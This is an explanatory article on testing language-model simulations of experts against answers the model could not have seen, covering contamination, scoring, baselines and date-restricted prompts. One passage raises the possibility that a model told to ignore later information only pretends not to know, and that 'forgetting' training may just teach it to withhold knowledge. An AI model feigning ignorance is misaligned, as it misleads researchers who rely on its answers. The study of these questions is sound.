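# How to check simulated experts against answers the model could not have seen

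## What a simulated expert is and why checking one can be circular

A simulated expert is a language model (a program trained on a very large amount of writing to produce text) that answers as a named expert, a type of expert such as a tax lawyer, or a member of a school of thought. Its target is the real person, panel or school whose views it should reproduce. Researchers build simulated experts because consulting real ones takes time and money, and real experts often do not reply. It is hard to establish whether the simulated answers match what the experts think, mainly because the model may already have seen the experts' views.

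Suppose an analyst has to brief a legislator in the autumn of 2026 on Proposition 40, a California ballot measure for a one-time 5% tax on the net worth of billionaires. She asks a model to answer as Daron Acemoglu, the MIT economist and Nobel laureate, and it replies that high estate taxes, together with taxes on capital income, would work better. The reply is plausible, because Acemoglu wrote nearly the same thing in a comment on a wealth-tax poll by the Clark Center, which regularly surveys economists on policy. But in September 2026 he and five other laureates signed an open letter endorsing Proposition 40, according to Common Dreams' *Nobel-Winning Economists Say California Billionaire Tax Could Be 'Turning Point'*. The reply would have misled the legislator about Acemoglu's position on the measure, even though a person can prefer estate taxes and still vote for Proposition 40.

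A model whose training data included the letter might have answered correctly by repeating it, but the analyst could have found that answer in a newspaper. She needs a simulation for the next tax, on which Acemoglu has published nothing, and she can't learn much from either the wrong answer or the right one about how the model would do there.

### Ways to build one, and what to aim at

The quickest method is a persona prompt, which describes the expert the model should imitate. *Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (Hansen, Horton and colleagues, 2025) used a template with a forecaster's name, university, job title and employer. *FOMC In Silico* (Kazinnik and Sinclair, 2026) used fuller portraits of members of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. Its portrait of Kevin Warsh covers his speaking style, usual worries and policy leanings. Such a prompt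 mostly makes the model draw on whatever its training data held about the person, which is a great deal for Acemoglu but may be next to nothing for a mid-ranking official at a state tax board.

Builders can also put the expert's own words into the prompt. Kazinnik and Sinclair add each member's recent speeches and interviews. Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026), in *CFOs Meet LLMs*, had a model play the chief financial officers of particular companies and, where possible, supplied up to twelve of the same person's earlier answers to the same survey question. Those earlier answers helped more than anything else they supplied.

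Fine-tuning changes the model itself. *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (Lin, 2025) defines it as further training of an already trained model on a smaller, more specific dataset. A group of philosophers fine-tuned GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, on the writings of Daniel Dennett.

Whichever method the builder picks, the underlying model has a training cutoff, the date after which, according to the developer, its training data contain nothing. The makers of the largest commercial models typically publish this date but not the data, as Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) point out in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, so outsiders have to take the date on trust. Later text can also reach the model through a web-search tool, a speech in the prompt or fine-tuning. Graham and colleagues left web search on and instructed the model to use nothing from after the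 survey date, which is a weaker safeguard than using a model that never had access to the material.

Choosing what a simulation should match needs as much thought as choosing the method. A single person is the easiest target to describe, because Acemoglu either endorses the tax or he doesn't. For a panel, the simulation should match the whole distribution of answers. *About 70% of tax scholars would vote against California's billionaire tax* (Gioino, 2026) reports a survey that Jeff Hoopes of the University of North Carolina ran among members of the National Tax Association, a professional group made up mostly of academic economists, accountants and lawyers. Of 105 respondents, 73 would vote against Proposition 40 and 32 for it. A simulated panel of 105 scholars who all vote no would get the majority right and match almost 70% of the individuals, but it would miss every supporter and the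 fact that the lawyers leaned the other way, with nine of fifteen in favour.

A school of thought has no membership list, so somebody has to decide whose statements represent it. Labels can mislead. Hoopes found two camps among the opponents of Proposition 40, one of which would favour wealth taxes in general but thought this version was a bad one. A model told to answer as "an economist who favours wealth taxes" would quite likely endorse the proposition, although some real economists who fit that description would not. "What economists think" doesn't identify a single view to check against either, since all six laureates supported the measure while 49 of the 69 economists in Hoopes's survey opposed it.

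### Fidelity is not accuracy

Fidelity is how closely simulated answers match what the target says. Accuracy is how closely an answer matches the facts or the later outcome, regardless of what the target says. Studies of simulated experts often report both, and readers can easily mistake a good result on one for a good result on the other.

A simulation's accuracy is different from its likeness to the expert. Suppose an economist forecasts inflation of 2%, her simulation forecasts 4%, and inflation turns out to be 3%. Both miss by one point, so they are equally accurate, but the simulation is a poor likeness because its forecast is two points from hers. If it had forecast 3%, it would have been exactly right but still one point away from her forecast. A simulation can be more accurate than the expert only by giving a different answer.

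A simulation that forecasts better than the experts it imitates is therefore an inaccurate portrait of them, even if its forecasts are useful. The simulated forecasters that Hansen and colleagues built often had lower errors than the real panel. In an earlier example, from *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022), most of the simulated participants in one experiment gave perfectly correct values for obscure quantities such as the melting point of aluminium, which few real people could do. The paper calls this a "hyper-accuracy distortion" and suggests that the additional training that makes newer models more truthful may be the cause. Experts know more than the public, but they also have gaps in their knowledge and make habitual errors, which a faithful simulation has to reproduce.

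Graham and colleagues are clearer than most about what they are testing. They try to predict the optimism score that a particular finance chief would report in a particular quarter, and they explicitly say they are not testing how well a model predicts the economy. If finance chiefs are too optimistic, a faithful simulation must give scores that are too high by the same amount.

The California tax shows why an analyst has to choose between a simulation that matches the expert and one that is accurate. According to KJZZ's *Two economists studied California's billionaire tax. They reached wildly different conclusions* (2026), Gabriel Zucman of Berkeley co-authored an estimate that the tax could raise about $100 billion, while Joshua Rauh of Stanford calculates that it would cost the state $39 billion because billionaires would leave and stop paying income tax there. If one of them turns out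 to be badly wrong, a faithful simulation of him will be badly wrong too. The analyst still needs that faithful simulation if she wants to know what he will tell a legislative committee, but if she is trying to forecast the budget, she needs accuracy, whether or not the simulation resembles either economist.

### Four routes to circularity

Checking whether a simulated expert answers as the real one would is circular when the evidence comes from the same material, or the same choices, as the simulation. The simulation is then likely to agree with the evidence even if the model would not match the expert on a new question. This can happen in four ways, and several can occur in a single study.

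**The answer was in the training data.** Suppose the analyst tests her simulated Acemoglu on old Clark Center polls. The centre's website lists each economist's vote by name, so a high score may show only that the model was trained on those pages. Hints in the training data can also raise the score. Market Realist's *Nobel prize-winning economist reveals why he thinks 'US democracy may not survive'* (2026) reports that Acemoglu had already discussed the California proposal by February, so the September letter is not a clean test even for a model with a cutoff in, say, June 2026.

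A model's score on questions it has seen will overstate its score on questions it has not. This does no harm if the tested questions are the only ones anybody cares about. Few researchers have tested models on new questions. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 studies that compared language models with human research subjects, only one of which used new scenarios. Besides using answers produced after the model's training data was collected, researchers can use private ones. The finance chiefs' individual answers in Graham and colleagues' study were never public, and a contract keeps them out of the developer's training data, so the model could not have memorised them.

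**The analyst might ask a second model** whether the simulated answer sounds like Acemoglu. Both models trained on much the same text. If that text includes many of his remarks about estate taxes but little about his view of this measure, both models will be skewed in the same way, and the second will miss the first one's mistake. Two models can agree with each other for reasons unrelated to the person. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), which studied ordinary people, found that a simulation built from someone's demographic details agreed more with a simulation that had no information about that person than with the person.

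Automated checks can establish whether a model follows its persona prompt at all. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) used a classifier to identify which of 43 personas had written posts and comments. The classifier was right 32.6% of the time, compared with 2.3% by chance, so the personas clearly affected the text. But this test treated the assigned persona as the correct answer, and a prompt that describes a real economist wrongly can still strongly affect the text.

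**The builder tuned the prompt on the test questions.** Suppose the builder has twenty of Acemoglu's yes-or-no positions, tries thirty wordings of the persona prompt, and reports the best score. Even if every wording produced only independent coin flips, there would be about a five in six chance that at least one scored 14 or more out of 20. A reader who sees only the winning prompt and its 70% score can't tell whether the result was luck. Manning and Horton, whose method Hullman and colleagues describe, avoid this problem by randomly splitting a defined set of scenarios, choosing the prompt on one part and measuring it on the other. The resulting score applies to that set of scenarios and may not hold for a kind of tax that was not in it.

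Builders can also write the answer into the prompt without any repeated trials. Kazinnik and Sinclair's description of Warsh for April 2026 already states that he "argues that current conditions warrant rate cuts". A simulated Warsh that then recommends a cut is repeating what the prompt said. This is reasonable enough for their purpose, since they score the interest rate the whole committee settles on, and Warsh's public views are fair information for predicting it. But his simulated vote would be very weak evidence that the model can work out Warsh's position.

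Analysts can mistake a plausible answer for an accurate one. When a simulated Acemoglu talks about inequality, institutions and the political power of the rich, the analyst recognises him and stops checking. Language models are very good at producing text that seems right in this way. Hullman and colleagues list several versions of this mistake in published research: judging by eye that the output looks right, treating a model's stated reasons as corroboration, and counting it as evidence when lay readers cannot tell human text from machine text.

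The weakness is that opposite answers can be equally plausible. "Acemoglu backs the tax because billionaires have too much political power" and "Acemoglu would rather see higher estate taxes" both fit positions he has publicly endorsed, and a reader who saw only one would probably accept it. Specialists can misjudge plausibility too. When the six laureates endorsed the measure, Hoopes, a tax researcher, was "baffled" because even the left-leaning economists he knew opposed it. If a model had predicted the letter a month earlier, he might well have marked the prediction as a failure of the simulation.

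### Three tests

Researchers have three main ways to avoid this circularity. A post-cutoff test compares simulated answers with positions that experts first stated after the model's training cutoff. This keeps the answers out of the training data if the developer's cutoff date is right and the expert gave no earlier hints, but the result is still open to doubt if another model judges whether the answers match. In a blind judgment, real experts rate answers, or try to pick out the target expert's own, without knowing which are real and which are simulated. This replaces the model judge and compares a plausible answer with a genuine one, but a model that has memorised the genuine answer will pass easily. The third test compares a simulated panel's figures with those from a Delphi study, a survey in rounds in which real experts answer separately, see an anonymous summary and revise their answers.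 Comparing figures leaves less room for subjective impressions, but if the study was online before the cutoff, its results may be in the training data.

None of these prevents a builder from rewording the prompt until the score looks good. To prevent that, the builder has to hold back some of the questions, or finalize the prompt and the scoring before anyone compares the simulated answers with the real ones.

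## Setting the target, the score and the pass mark before the test

Before running the test, the analyst should write down what the simulation is for, whose answers it should match, which questions the test will include, how she will score it and what score counts as a pass. Otherwise she can pick the combination that makes the simulation look best, perhaps without noticing.

Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, measured how much such choices matter. The study simulated the same 85 people's answers to two psychology questionnaires in 252 ways, varying only the model, its randomness or reasoning setting, the personal details in the prompt and the number of items presented at once. A researcher could have defended any of these set-ups. Among the real people, scores on the two questionnaires had a correlation of 0.26 (1 means that the scores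 rise and fall exactly together, 0 that they are unrelated). Across the simulated samples, the correlation ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. One set-up came very close to the real figure, at 0.24, but raising its randomness setting from 1 to 1.5 changed the result to −0.18.

As with the thirty prompt wordings, some of these set-ups will do well by luck. Cummins repeatedly split the real people into two halves and checked whether the simulations or one human half better predicted the correlation in the other half. At least one set-up beat the human half in 99.7% of the splits, although on average only 45% of set-ups did. A builder who reports only the best set-up can therefore almost always claim to have matched a human sample.

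### Writing the plan

The intended use comes first because the target, the score and the pass mark depend on it. If the legislator wants to know whether Acemoglu will back the next wealth tax, the target is one man on a particular date, the questions are yes-or-no proposals, and the natural score is the share the simulation gets right. If she wants to know how divided tax scholars will be, the target is everyone on a membership list, and the score has to compare the simulated percentages with the real ones.

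The pass mark should also depend on how the simulated answers will be used. Hullman and colleagues distinguish exploratory work, where simulated answers help researchers decide what to ask real people next, from confirmatory work, where the simulated answers are themselves the evidence. An analyst drafting a survey of real economists can tolerate a simulation that is often wrong, because the real answers will replace the simulated ones.

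The tester should define a pool of questions and draw from it at random, since a hand-picked set can make the simulation look more accurate than it is. Hullman and colleagues describe a study that repeated 156 psychology and management experiments with language models. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. A tester who included only the effects found in people would have seen only the 81% figure. For the same reason, a test of a simulated economist needs proposals that the real economist opposes as well as ones she supports.

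The choice of question pool can change which model scores better. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) compared a purpose-built model with Claude Opus 5.5, a general model from Anthropic that saw only a few examples. On opinion questions from survey families in the purpose-built model's training, about 6% of either model's simulated answers would have to change to match the real percentages. On new questions, the figure was 4.7% for the purpose-built model and 3.3% for Claude. The second result is more relevant to an analyst who wants to ask about a new tax.

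Researchers often preregister their plan, which means filing it in a dated public registry. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and had a model answer surveys as each of them. They registered their questions, scores and statistical tests as the fieldwork began. But the registration specified only "a state-of-the-art language model" and no prompt, which left open the kind of choices that Cummins varied. For a simulated expert, the plan should name the model version, the settings and the full prompt. Where the wording is arbitrary, the analyst can vary it, as Lin advises, and commit in advance to reporting every version.

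A researcher can still depart from her registered plan, as long as she reports the change. The 2026 revision of the interview study, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, lists ten departures from its registration. One of them made the test harder and fairer by dropping 27 of the 177 survey questions, because the interview had asked nearly the same thing.

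### Six scores and what they miss

In the formulas, n is the number of questions, tᵢ is the target's answer to question i, sᵢ is the simulation's answer, and Σ is the sum over all questions. Both answers use an ordered scale, such as 1 for "strongly disagree" to 5 for "strongly agree".

The exact match is the share of questions on which the two answers are identical:

exact match = (number of questions with sᵢ = tᵢ) / n

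By this score, "agree" in place of "strongly agree" is as bad as "strongly disagree". The near match also accepts answers one step away:

near match = (number of questions with |sᵢ − tᵢ| ≤ 1) / n

This is more forgiving, perhaps too forgiving. A simulation that answered 3 to every question would be counted as right whenever the expert chose 2, 3 or 4, so it could score very well on a cautious academic without giving the analyst any useful information.

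The mean absolute error is the average distance between the answers:

MAE = (1/n) Σ |sᵢ − tᵢ|

Mean absolute error doesn't distinguish many small errors from a few large ones. Over eight questions on a five-point scale, a simulation that is one step off on four of them has an error of 0.5. A simulation that is exactly right on seven but answers "strongly agree" on the eighth, where the expert strongly disagrees, also has an error of 0.5. The second is probably much worse for a policy brief.

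Correlation measures whether the simulation's answers rise and fall with the expert's. With s̄ and t̄ as the two averages, it is:

r = Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(tᵢ − t̄) / √[Σ (sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ (tᵢ − t̄)²]

A constant error doesn't affect a correlation. If the expert answers 1, 2, 3, 4 and the simulation answers 2, 3, 4, 5, the correlation is 1 but the exact-match score is zero. A single wrong value can also greatly change a correlation computed from only a few points. Park and colleagues first reported a correlation of 0.98 between the real and simulated effects in five experiments. They later found that their script had divided by the wrong quantity for one experiment, and the corrected figure for the same simulations was 0.68. Running the scoring script on made-up answers before any real ones arrive is an easy way to catch such mistakes.

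Some simulations give a probability instead of an answer. If pᵢ is the probability the simulation gives that the target will say yes, and oᵢ is 1 if the target does say yes and 0 if not, the Brier score is:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Lower scores are better, and a simulation that says 50% every time gets 0.25. A simulation can score well without distinguishing between proposals. For example, if an economist supports nine proposals in ten, a simulation that always says 90% gets 0.09. The plan must also specify whether oᵢ records what the expert said, which tests fidelity, or what later happened, which tests accuracy.

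For a panel, the analyst needs a distance between two distributions. The total variation distance is the simplest. If Pₖ is the share of the real panel that chose answer k and Qₖ is the share of the simulated panel, then:

TVD = ½ Σ |Pₖ − Qₖ|, adding up over the possible answers

The total variation distance equals the share of simulated answers that would have to change for the percentages to agree. The unanimous panel of 105 simulated tax scholars, which misses all 32 supporters in Hoopes's survey, is 0.30 away from the real one. A panel with exactly 32 supporters scores 0, even if they are the wrong 32 people. It would then match only 41 of the 105 individuals, whereas the unanimous panel matches 73. The total variation distance also ignores the order of the answers, so on a five-point scale some researchers prefer the earth mover's distance, which counts how many steps the answers would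 have to move. A panel test also needs a measure of spread, meaning how widely the answers differ.

No score is enough alone, so the plan should include all six, with one named as the main score and the others listed as secondary. Otherwise, researchers could emphasise whichever score came out best, even if the simulation did badly on another. Among Cummins's set-ups, those that ranked the people better on one questionnaire tended to estimate the correlation between the questionnaires less accurately.

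### Four baselines

An analyst can't interpret a score until she knows what score she could have got without simulating anyone. A baseline is a simple rule whose score the simulation must beat. The four baselines below each guard against a different mistake.

The first is the most common answer, meaning the one that most people in the expert's field give to each question. In the revised interview study, always giving the most common answer was right 59.3% of the time on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, where random guessing would be right 35% of the time. A simulation that had only each person's age, sex, race and politics scored 60.4%. That was only 1.1 points better than giving the most common answer, though it would have looked like a clear success if compared only with guessing.

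Running the same model without a persona shows what the persona adds. Many answers that look like Acemoglu's may be the model's default answers about taxes. Park and colleagues' demographic simulations had 75% agreement with a simulation of nobody in particular and 61% with the real person. When the prompt also contained the interview and the person's other survey answers, agreement was 64% with the generic simulation and 73% with the real person. Cummins found that the set-up that most often beat the human benchmark contained no personal information, so its success did not come from imitating anyone.

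For a named expert, the hardest baseline to beat is usually her last known position. People who have published on a subject for years rarely change their minds, and a simulation that can't do better than a search of her old statements isn't worth building. The baseline's score depends heavily on the questions. It scores 100% if the analyst tests only questions on which the expert has kept the same position, and zero if the test contains only reversals. This is another reason to draw the questions by a rule. Where the expert has never addressed a proposal, someone has to choose the most similar earlier proposal she did address, before seeing her new answer.

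The last baseline is another expert from the same school of thought. If the target is an economist who favours taxing wealth, the analyst takes the real answers of a second economist who favours it and counts how often they match the target's. If the second economist matches 70% of the time and the simulation 66%, the simulation may have captured the school's views but nothing specific to the individual. That is enough if the school was the target. This baseline is useful mainly for comparison, because the second economist's answers to new questions are no easier to get than the target's. For a panel, the equivalent baseline is the agreement between two human panels.

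Gao, Han and Liang (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, express the baseline as an amount of data. They train an ordinary statistical model on more and more real cases until its error is as low as the language model's. That took about 20 cases for hourly wages and about 600 for home ownership. Park and colleagues similarly found that answers from about 200 people were enough to match their interview-based simulations on a given question. If 20 real answers would do as well as the simulation, an analyst might as well collect them.

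### The human ceiling

Even the expert herself would not match all her answers if somebody asked the same questions again. People misread questions, waver and change their minds. The score she reaches on the second attempt is the human ceiling, and many studies divide the simulation's score by it:

normalised accuracy = simulation's accuracy / target's own retest accuracy

The best-known figure of this kind comes from the first version of the interview study. Two weeks after the first round, the 1,052 participants took the surveys again and gave the same answer to 81.25% of the General Social Survey questions. The simulations, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o with the interview in the prompt, matched 68.85% of the first-round answers. Dividing 68.85 by 81.25 gives 0.85, hence the claim that the simulations were 85% as accurate as the people themselves. This is not a raw agreement rate, as *Identity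 from the Outside* (2026), a paper on personality clones, warns, and the simulations got nearly a third of the answers wrong.

Later work has raised the scores but made the 85% look less impressive. Park and colleagues reran the study with Claude Opus 5.5 on the 150 questions that passed their screening. The simulations matched 69.4% of participants' answers when given only the interview, and 72.8% when also given other survey answers. Participants matched 79.5% of their own answers on a retest. In a side test on 50 participants, replacing GPT-4o with the best of the newer OpenAI models added five points but left the simulation ten points below the retest. Hullman and colleagues summarise work by a separate group, which built simulations of about 2,000 people and recovered 88% of their consistency on behavioural economics experiments.

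The trouble with dividing by the ceiling is that the scale doesn't start at zero. On the revised figures, the commonest-answer rule has a normalised accuracy of 0.75 (59.3 divided by 79.5), although it knows nothing about anyone. The interview simulation's 0.87 looks much less remarkable beside that. Park and colleagues no longer use normalised accuracy as their headline and instead print the raw score next to the retest. A more informative single number is the share of the gap that the simulation closes:

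share of gap closed = (simulation − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

When the baseline is the most common answer, the interview simulation closes 50% of the gap, the combined simulation closes 67%, and the demographic simulation closes about 5%.

"Ceiling" is a slightly misleading name, because a simulation can score above it. Suppose an expert has a favoured answer to every yes-or-no question and gives it with probability p, independently each time. She then repeats herself with probability p² + (1 − p)². A simulation that always picks her favoured answer matches her with probability p. If she repeats herself 80% of the time, p is about 0.89, so a perfect simulation would score 89%, above the 80% ceiling.

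None of these figures measures how well a model can imitate an economist. The participants were ordinary adults answering questions about work, religion and politics, and for about 41% of the questions the interview either stated the answer or strongly implied it. An expert's consistency on technical questions could be higher or lower than 80%, and the only way to find out is to ask her twice. The interval matters too, because she may remember her answers after two weeks and may have changed her mind after two years. On 108 of 131 survey questions, Park and colleagues' participants were more consistent over two weeks than earlier panels were estimated to be over two years. People who agree to a second round may also be easier to simulate, since those who didn't return were about four points harder to predict. If the analyst can't get a retest, it is better to report the raw score and the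 baselines than to use the 80% from another study.

### A worked example

In an invented example, an analyst tests a simulated economist on 60 questions. The simulation matches 66% of the real economist's answers, averaged over five runs. Repeating her last known position matches 55%, and she matches 80% of her own first answers when she answers again two weeks later.

The simulation closes (0.66 − 0.55) / (0.80 − 0.55) = 44% of the gap between the baseline and the ceiling, so more than half of what an analyst could hope to gain over a search of old statements is still missing. Dividing by the ceiling gives 0.66 / 0.80 = 0.83, which looks better, but the baseline gets 0.55 / 0.80 = 0.69 on the same measure. If she had set a pass mark of half the gap, the simulation would have failed, and she would have had a strong incentive to report 0.83 instead.

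Sixty questions is also a small sample. The usual 95% margin of error for a share is 1.96 × √[share × (1 − share) / n], which here is 1.96 × √(0.66 × 0.34 / 60), or about 12 points either way. The true score on questions of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 78%, which includes the baseline's 55%. Running the model more times would hardly help, because the uncertainty comes from the small number of questions. When Park and colleagues ran their interview simulations twice, for example, the two runs agreed on 96% of answers.

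The 12 points don't include the uncertainty in the baseline's 55%, which is also an estimate. If the analyst treated the two scores as coming from separate sets of questions, the uncertainty in their difference would be about 17 points either way. But the 12 points also don't account for both methods having answered the same 60 questions, which reduces the uncertainty. An easy or hard set moves both scores in the same direction, so much of the luck cancels when she compares the methods question by question. The difference between their scores depends only on the questions that one method got right and the other got wrong.

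Call the share on which only the simulation was right b, and the share on which only the baseline was right c. The difference between the scores is b − c, and its 95% interval is:

(b − c) ± 1.96 × √{[b + c − (b − c)²] / n}

If b is 18% and c is 7%, the simulation leads by 11 points, plus or minus 12, so the interval runs from about −1 to 23. That margin is narrower than 17 points either way, but the interval still includes zero. The result is therefore inconclusive, and the plan should allow for that verdict as well as pass and fail.

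The same effect occurred in the interview study. On personality traits, the preregistered tests treated each kind of simulation as a separate group of people and found no difference between the combined simulation and those built from the interview or the survey alone. Paired tests on the same data found the combined version clearly better, but they are weaker evidence because Park and colleagues had not preregistered them.

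To work out how many questions she needs, the analyst must decide how large a lead is worth detecting and how often she is willing to miss it. With b and c as above, she needs about 160 questions for an 80% chance that the interval will exclude zero when the true lead is 11 points. Without pairing, she would need just over 300. If the true lead is only five points and the two methods still differ on a quarter of the questions, she needs about 780 with pairing.

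These numbers assume that the questions are unrelated. If the 60 questions came in six batches of ten, each about a single tax, and results within a batch had a correlation of 0.2, they would give about as much information as 21 unrelated questions (60 divided by 1 + 9 × 0.2). Few experts will state 160 new positions between a model's training cutoff and an analyst's deadline. The analyst can instead pool questions across economists, with perhaps eight for each of twenty, or more if the simulated answers for one economist tend to be wrong together. The result would then describe how well the method works on economists like these, but the simulated Acemoglu could still be inaccurate.

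## Making sure the model has not seen the answers

Old positions, such as Acemoglu's Clark Center votes, are much easier to collect than new ones, but a model may recall them instead of working out what he would think. An answer of "agree" gets the same score either way, so the score can't be used to distinguish the two.

Contamination is the presence of a test's answers, or close hints of them, in what the model has read. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, set out the difficulty formally for economic forecasts. For a question about date t, a researcher wants to know

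Yₜ* = the answer of a model trained only on text up to t

but can observe only

Y = the answer of the same model trained on later text as well.

They prove that Y does not reveal Yₜ*. A correct answer may come from skill or from memory, and a wrong answer is no more informative, because the model may have stored the truth but reproduced the mistaken beliefs of forecasters at the time. Without further assumptions, Yₜ* could still take any possible value. The proof covers only what can be inferred from the answers alone, so evidence about the training data can still help.

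Lopez-Lira and colleagues suggest judging whether a task is at risk by asking whether an analyst would answer differently if she knew what happened later. Copying a company's name out of a document carries little risk, but judging whether a 2007 article about housing was optimistic carries a lot, because knowing about the 2008 crash affects the judgment. An expert's opinion on a policy is also a judgment, so tests on old opinions are at risk.

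### How much models remember

Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o, which has a training cutoff of October 2023, only the names and dates of economic figures and asked for the values. Its unemployment rates were off by an average of 0.03 percentage points for the 405 months before the cutoff and 0.26 points for the 17 months after. For the daily close of the S&P 500 share index, the error rose from 0.6% to 16.9%. When they showed the model a day's front-page headlines from *The Wall Street Journal*, it named the right month and year 90% of the time for days before the cutoff and 21% for days after.

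The model's recall was most accurate for prominent companies. In the decade before the cutoff, the share prices it gave were off by about 3% for the largest fifth of companies and 15% for the smallest. If the same pattern holds for opinions, a model will have memorised more of Acemoglu's votes than of a state tax official's, and a test on famous economists will overstate how well the method works for obscure ones.

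A model given Apple's recent prices can estimate the next one closely without remembering it, because the price seldom moves far in a month. This weakens one of their arguments. When they supplied the two previous month-end prices, the error for Apple before the cutoff fell from 36% to 6%, which they take as a sign that the first test had missed much of what the model knew. But the same hint brought the error down to 4% after the cutoff, when the model had nothing to remember. The direction of the move is a better measure. With the hint, the model got the direction right in 84% of months before the cutoff and 56% after, although the second figure rests on only about ten months.

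*Total Recall?*, a Federal Reserve study by Crane, Karra and Soto (2025), examined how a model's memory goes wrong by testing Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 without web search. The model recalled unemployment and inflation since 1990 precisely but missed many of the quarterly swings in economic growth. Government statisticians publish a first estimate of growth and revise it later. When asked for the first estimate, the model gave answers that resembled a weighted average, with about two-thirds of the weight on the first estimate and one-third on the revised one. A forecaster at the time would have had only the first. A model asked for an economist's 2015 view might blend it with her 2020 view in the same way, though the study did not test opinions.

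They also tested whether the model could identify which figures had been published by a given date. For each day in a 60-week period starting in January 2014, they told it to act as an analyst at 5pm and name the latest month for which an indicator was available. They asked ten times per day for each of 13 indicators. For any single indicator, most of the ten answers cited a figure not yet published on at most 7% of days. But this happened for at least one of the 13 on 20.2% of days, so a simulated forecaster who needs all of them would often use a figure that no real forecaster had yet.

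These errors cast doubt on the results of Hansen and colleagues, whose simulated forecasters often beat the real panel. When Crane and colleagues told their model to forecast from a past date using only what was known then, it did about as well as the professionals or slightly better. They warn that later information may explain part of the model's performance. Hansen and colleagues put recent economic figures in the prompt, which may have reduced the problem.

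### Date instructions and masked names

The easiest remedy is a date-restricted prompt, which tells the model to answer as if on a past date and ignore everything later. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to use no information from after 2010, then checked whether it correctly judged each quarter's growth to be above or below 2.5%. The instruction had no visible effect when it appeared only in the system message (the standing instructions that come before a conversation). The model was right 97.6% of the time for quarters up to 2010 and 98.0% of the time for later quarters.

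This is the result they emphasise, but it comes from the version that worked worst. When they repeated the instruction next to the question, the model declined to answer for 38 of the 51 later quarters and was right on 69% of the others. The stricter wording clearly changed the model's behaviour, but it still doesn't give the researcher a usable test. A refusal can't be scored, and the lower accuracy could just as easily mean that the model was pretending not to know as that it didn't know. Further training to make a model "forget" has the same weakness, since it may only teach the model to withhold what it knows.

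Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, looked for memorised text rather than numbers. They gave GPT-4o the first half of the descriptions of 10,000 bills in the US Congress and asked for the rest. It reproduced 344 exactly. When told to ignore anything after the bill's introduction, it reproduced 330. For financial headlines, a similar instruction raised the count from 60 to 73. These exact matches are strong evidence that the texts were in the model's training data, but only modest evidence that it failed to follow the instruction, because a bill's description already exists when the bill is introduced.

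High accuracy is a poor sign that a model remembers the answers, and the exact completions in the same study are much better evidence. GPT-4o correctly predicted whether a bill would pass the House 91.2% of the time, which Ludwig and colleagues attribute to the model having read about the bills. But only 7.4% of the bills passed, so predicting failure every time would have been right 92.6% of the time.

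Researchers also try masking, which means removing names, dates and numbers so that the model can't tell who the material is about. Lopez-Lira and colleagues masked the opening statements of company earnings calls. GPT-4o still identified every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft, and placed 93% of Apple's in the right quarter and year. It named the company in 66% of calls by large firms and 31% of calls by small ones.

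Masking worked better on short texts. Given a single masked headline about one of the largest firms, the model correctly named the company 7.5% of the time. Random guessing would have scored 1.4%, but always naming the company with the most headlines would have scored 7.0%, so the model gained very little from the text.

Given a month of masked headlines at once, the model named the company in 21% of cases before the cutoff and 29% after, although there were only 133 cases after. General knowledge of the company was evidently enough for the model to identify it without having read the headlines. An economist would probably be just as recognisable. If the analyst hides Acemoglu's name but leaves a paragraph on institutions, automation and inequality, the model may well guess who wrote it. If she removes those themes too, she has little left to simulate.

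### The no-leakage condition

Ludwig and colleagues state exactly what a test needs in order to avoid this problem, which they call training leakage. In the version below, r is a question that might be in the test. Dᵣ is 1 if the analyst includes it. Tᵣ records whether the model's training data contained it, and tᵣ is the true value, 1 for yes and 0 for no. The size of the model's error on the question is ℓᵣ, P stands for probability, and E is the average over all the tests she might have drawn. The condition is:

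E{ Σ Dᵣ × [P(Tᵣ = tᵣ | Dᵣ = 1) / P(Tᵣ = tᵣ) − 1] × ℓᵣ } = 0

The fraction compares how likely the question's training status was, given that she picked it, with how likely it was in general. If picking a question reveals nothing about whether the model has read it, the fraction is 1, the square bracket is zero and the condition holds. The condition also holds if having read a question makes no difference to the error.

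Suppose the model has read half of all the questions the analyst cares about, but 90% of the questions in her test, because she took them from popular websites. The bracket is 0.9/0.5 − 1 = 0.8 for a question it has read and 0.1/0.5 − 1 = −0.8 for one it hasn't. If the model gets 10% of the read questions and 40% of the unread ones wrong, its error rate is 13% on her test but 25% over all the questions she cares about. The left-hand side of the condition, divided by the number of questions in the test, is −0.12, which matches the 12 percentage points by which the test understates the model's error rate.

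She can meet the condition by using only questions that the model can't have read. She can also meet it by drawing questions at random from a complete list, but it is easy to go wrong this way. A random draw from ten years of Clark Center votes meets the condition even if the model has read them all. The score is then a fair estimate of how well the model reproduces those votes, which she could have looked up.

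The condition therefore ensures that a test represents some population of questions, but the analyst still has to choose the right population. An analyst who wants to know about the next tax needs questions the model hasn't read, which the proof by Lopez-Lira and colleagues also requires.

### The case for date-restricted prompts

Some researchers think date-restricted prompts work well enough to survey the past. Wu, Xi and Xie (2025), in *LLM Survey Framework*, gave GPT-4.1 the personal details of 200 respondents to a New York Fed survey and asked about expected inflation. The prompt set a past date and added, "Do not reference or rely on any events or developments that occurred afterwards." Other researchers had run the experiment on real people in ten waves between 2018 and 2023. Wu, Xi and Xie extended it to more than 50 waves, going back to 1990. Nobody can now survey the households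 of 1990, so the method would be very valuable if it worked.

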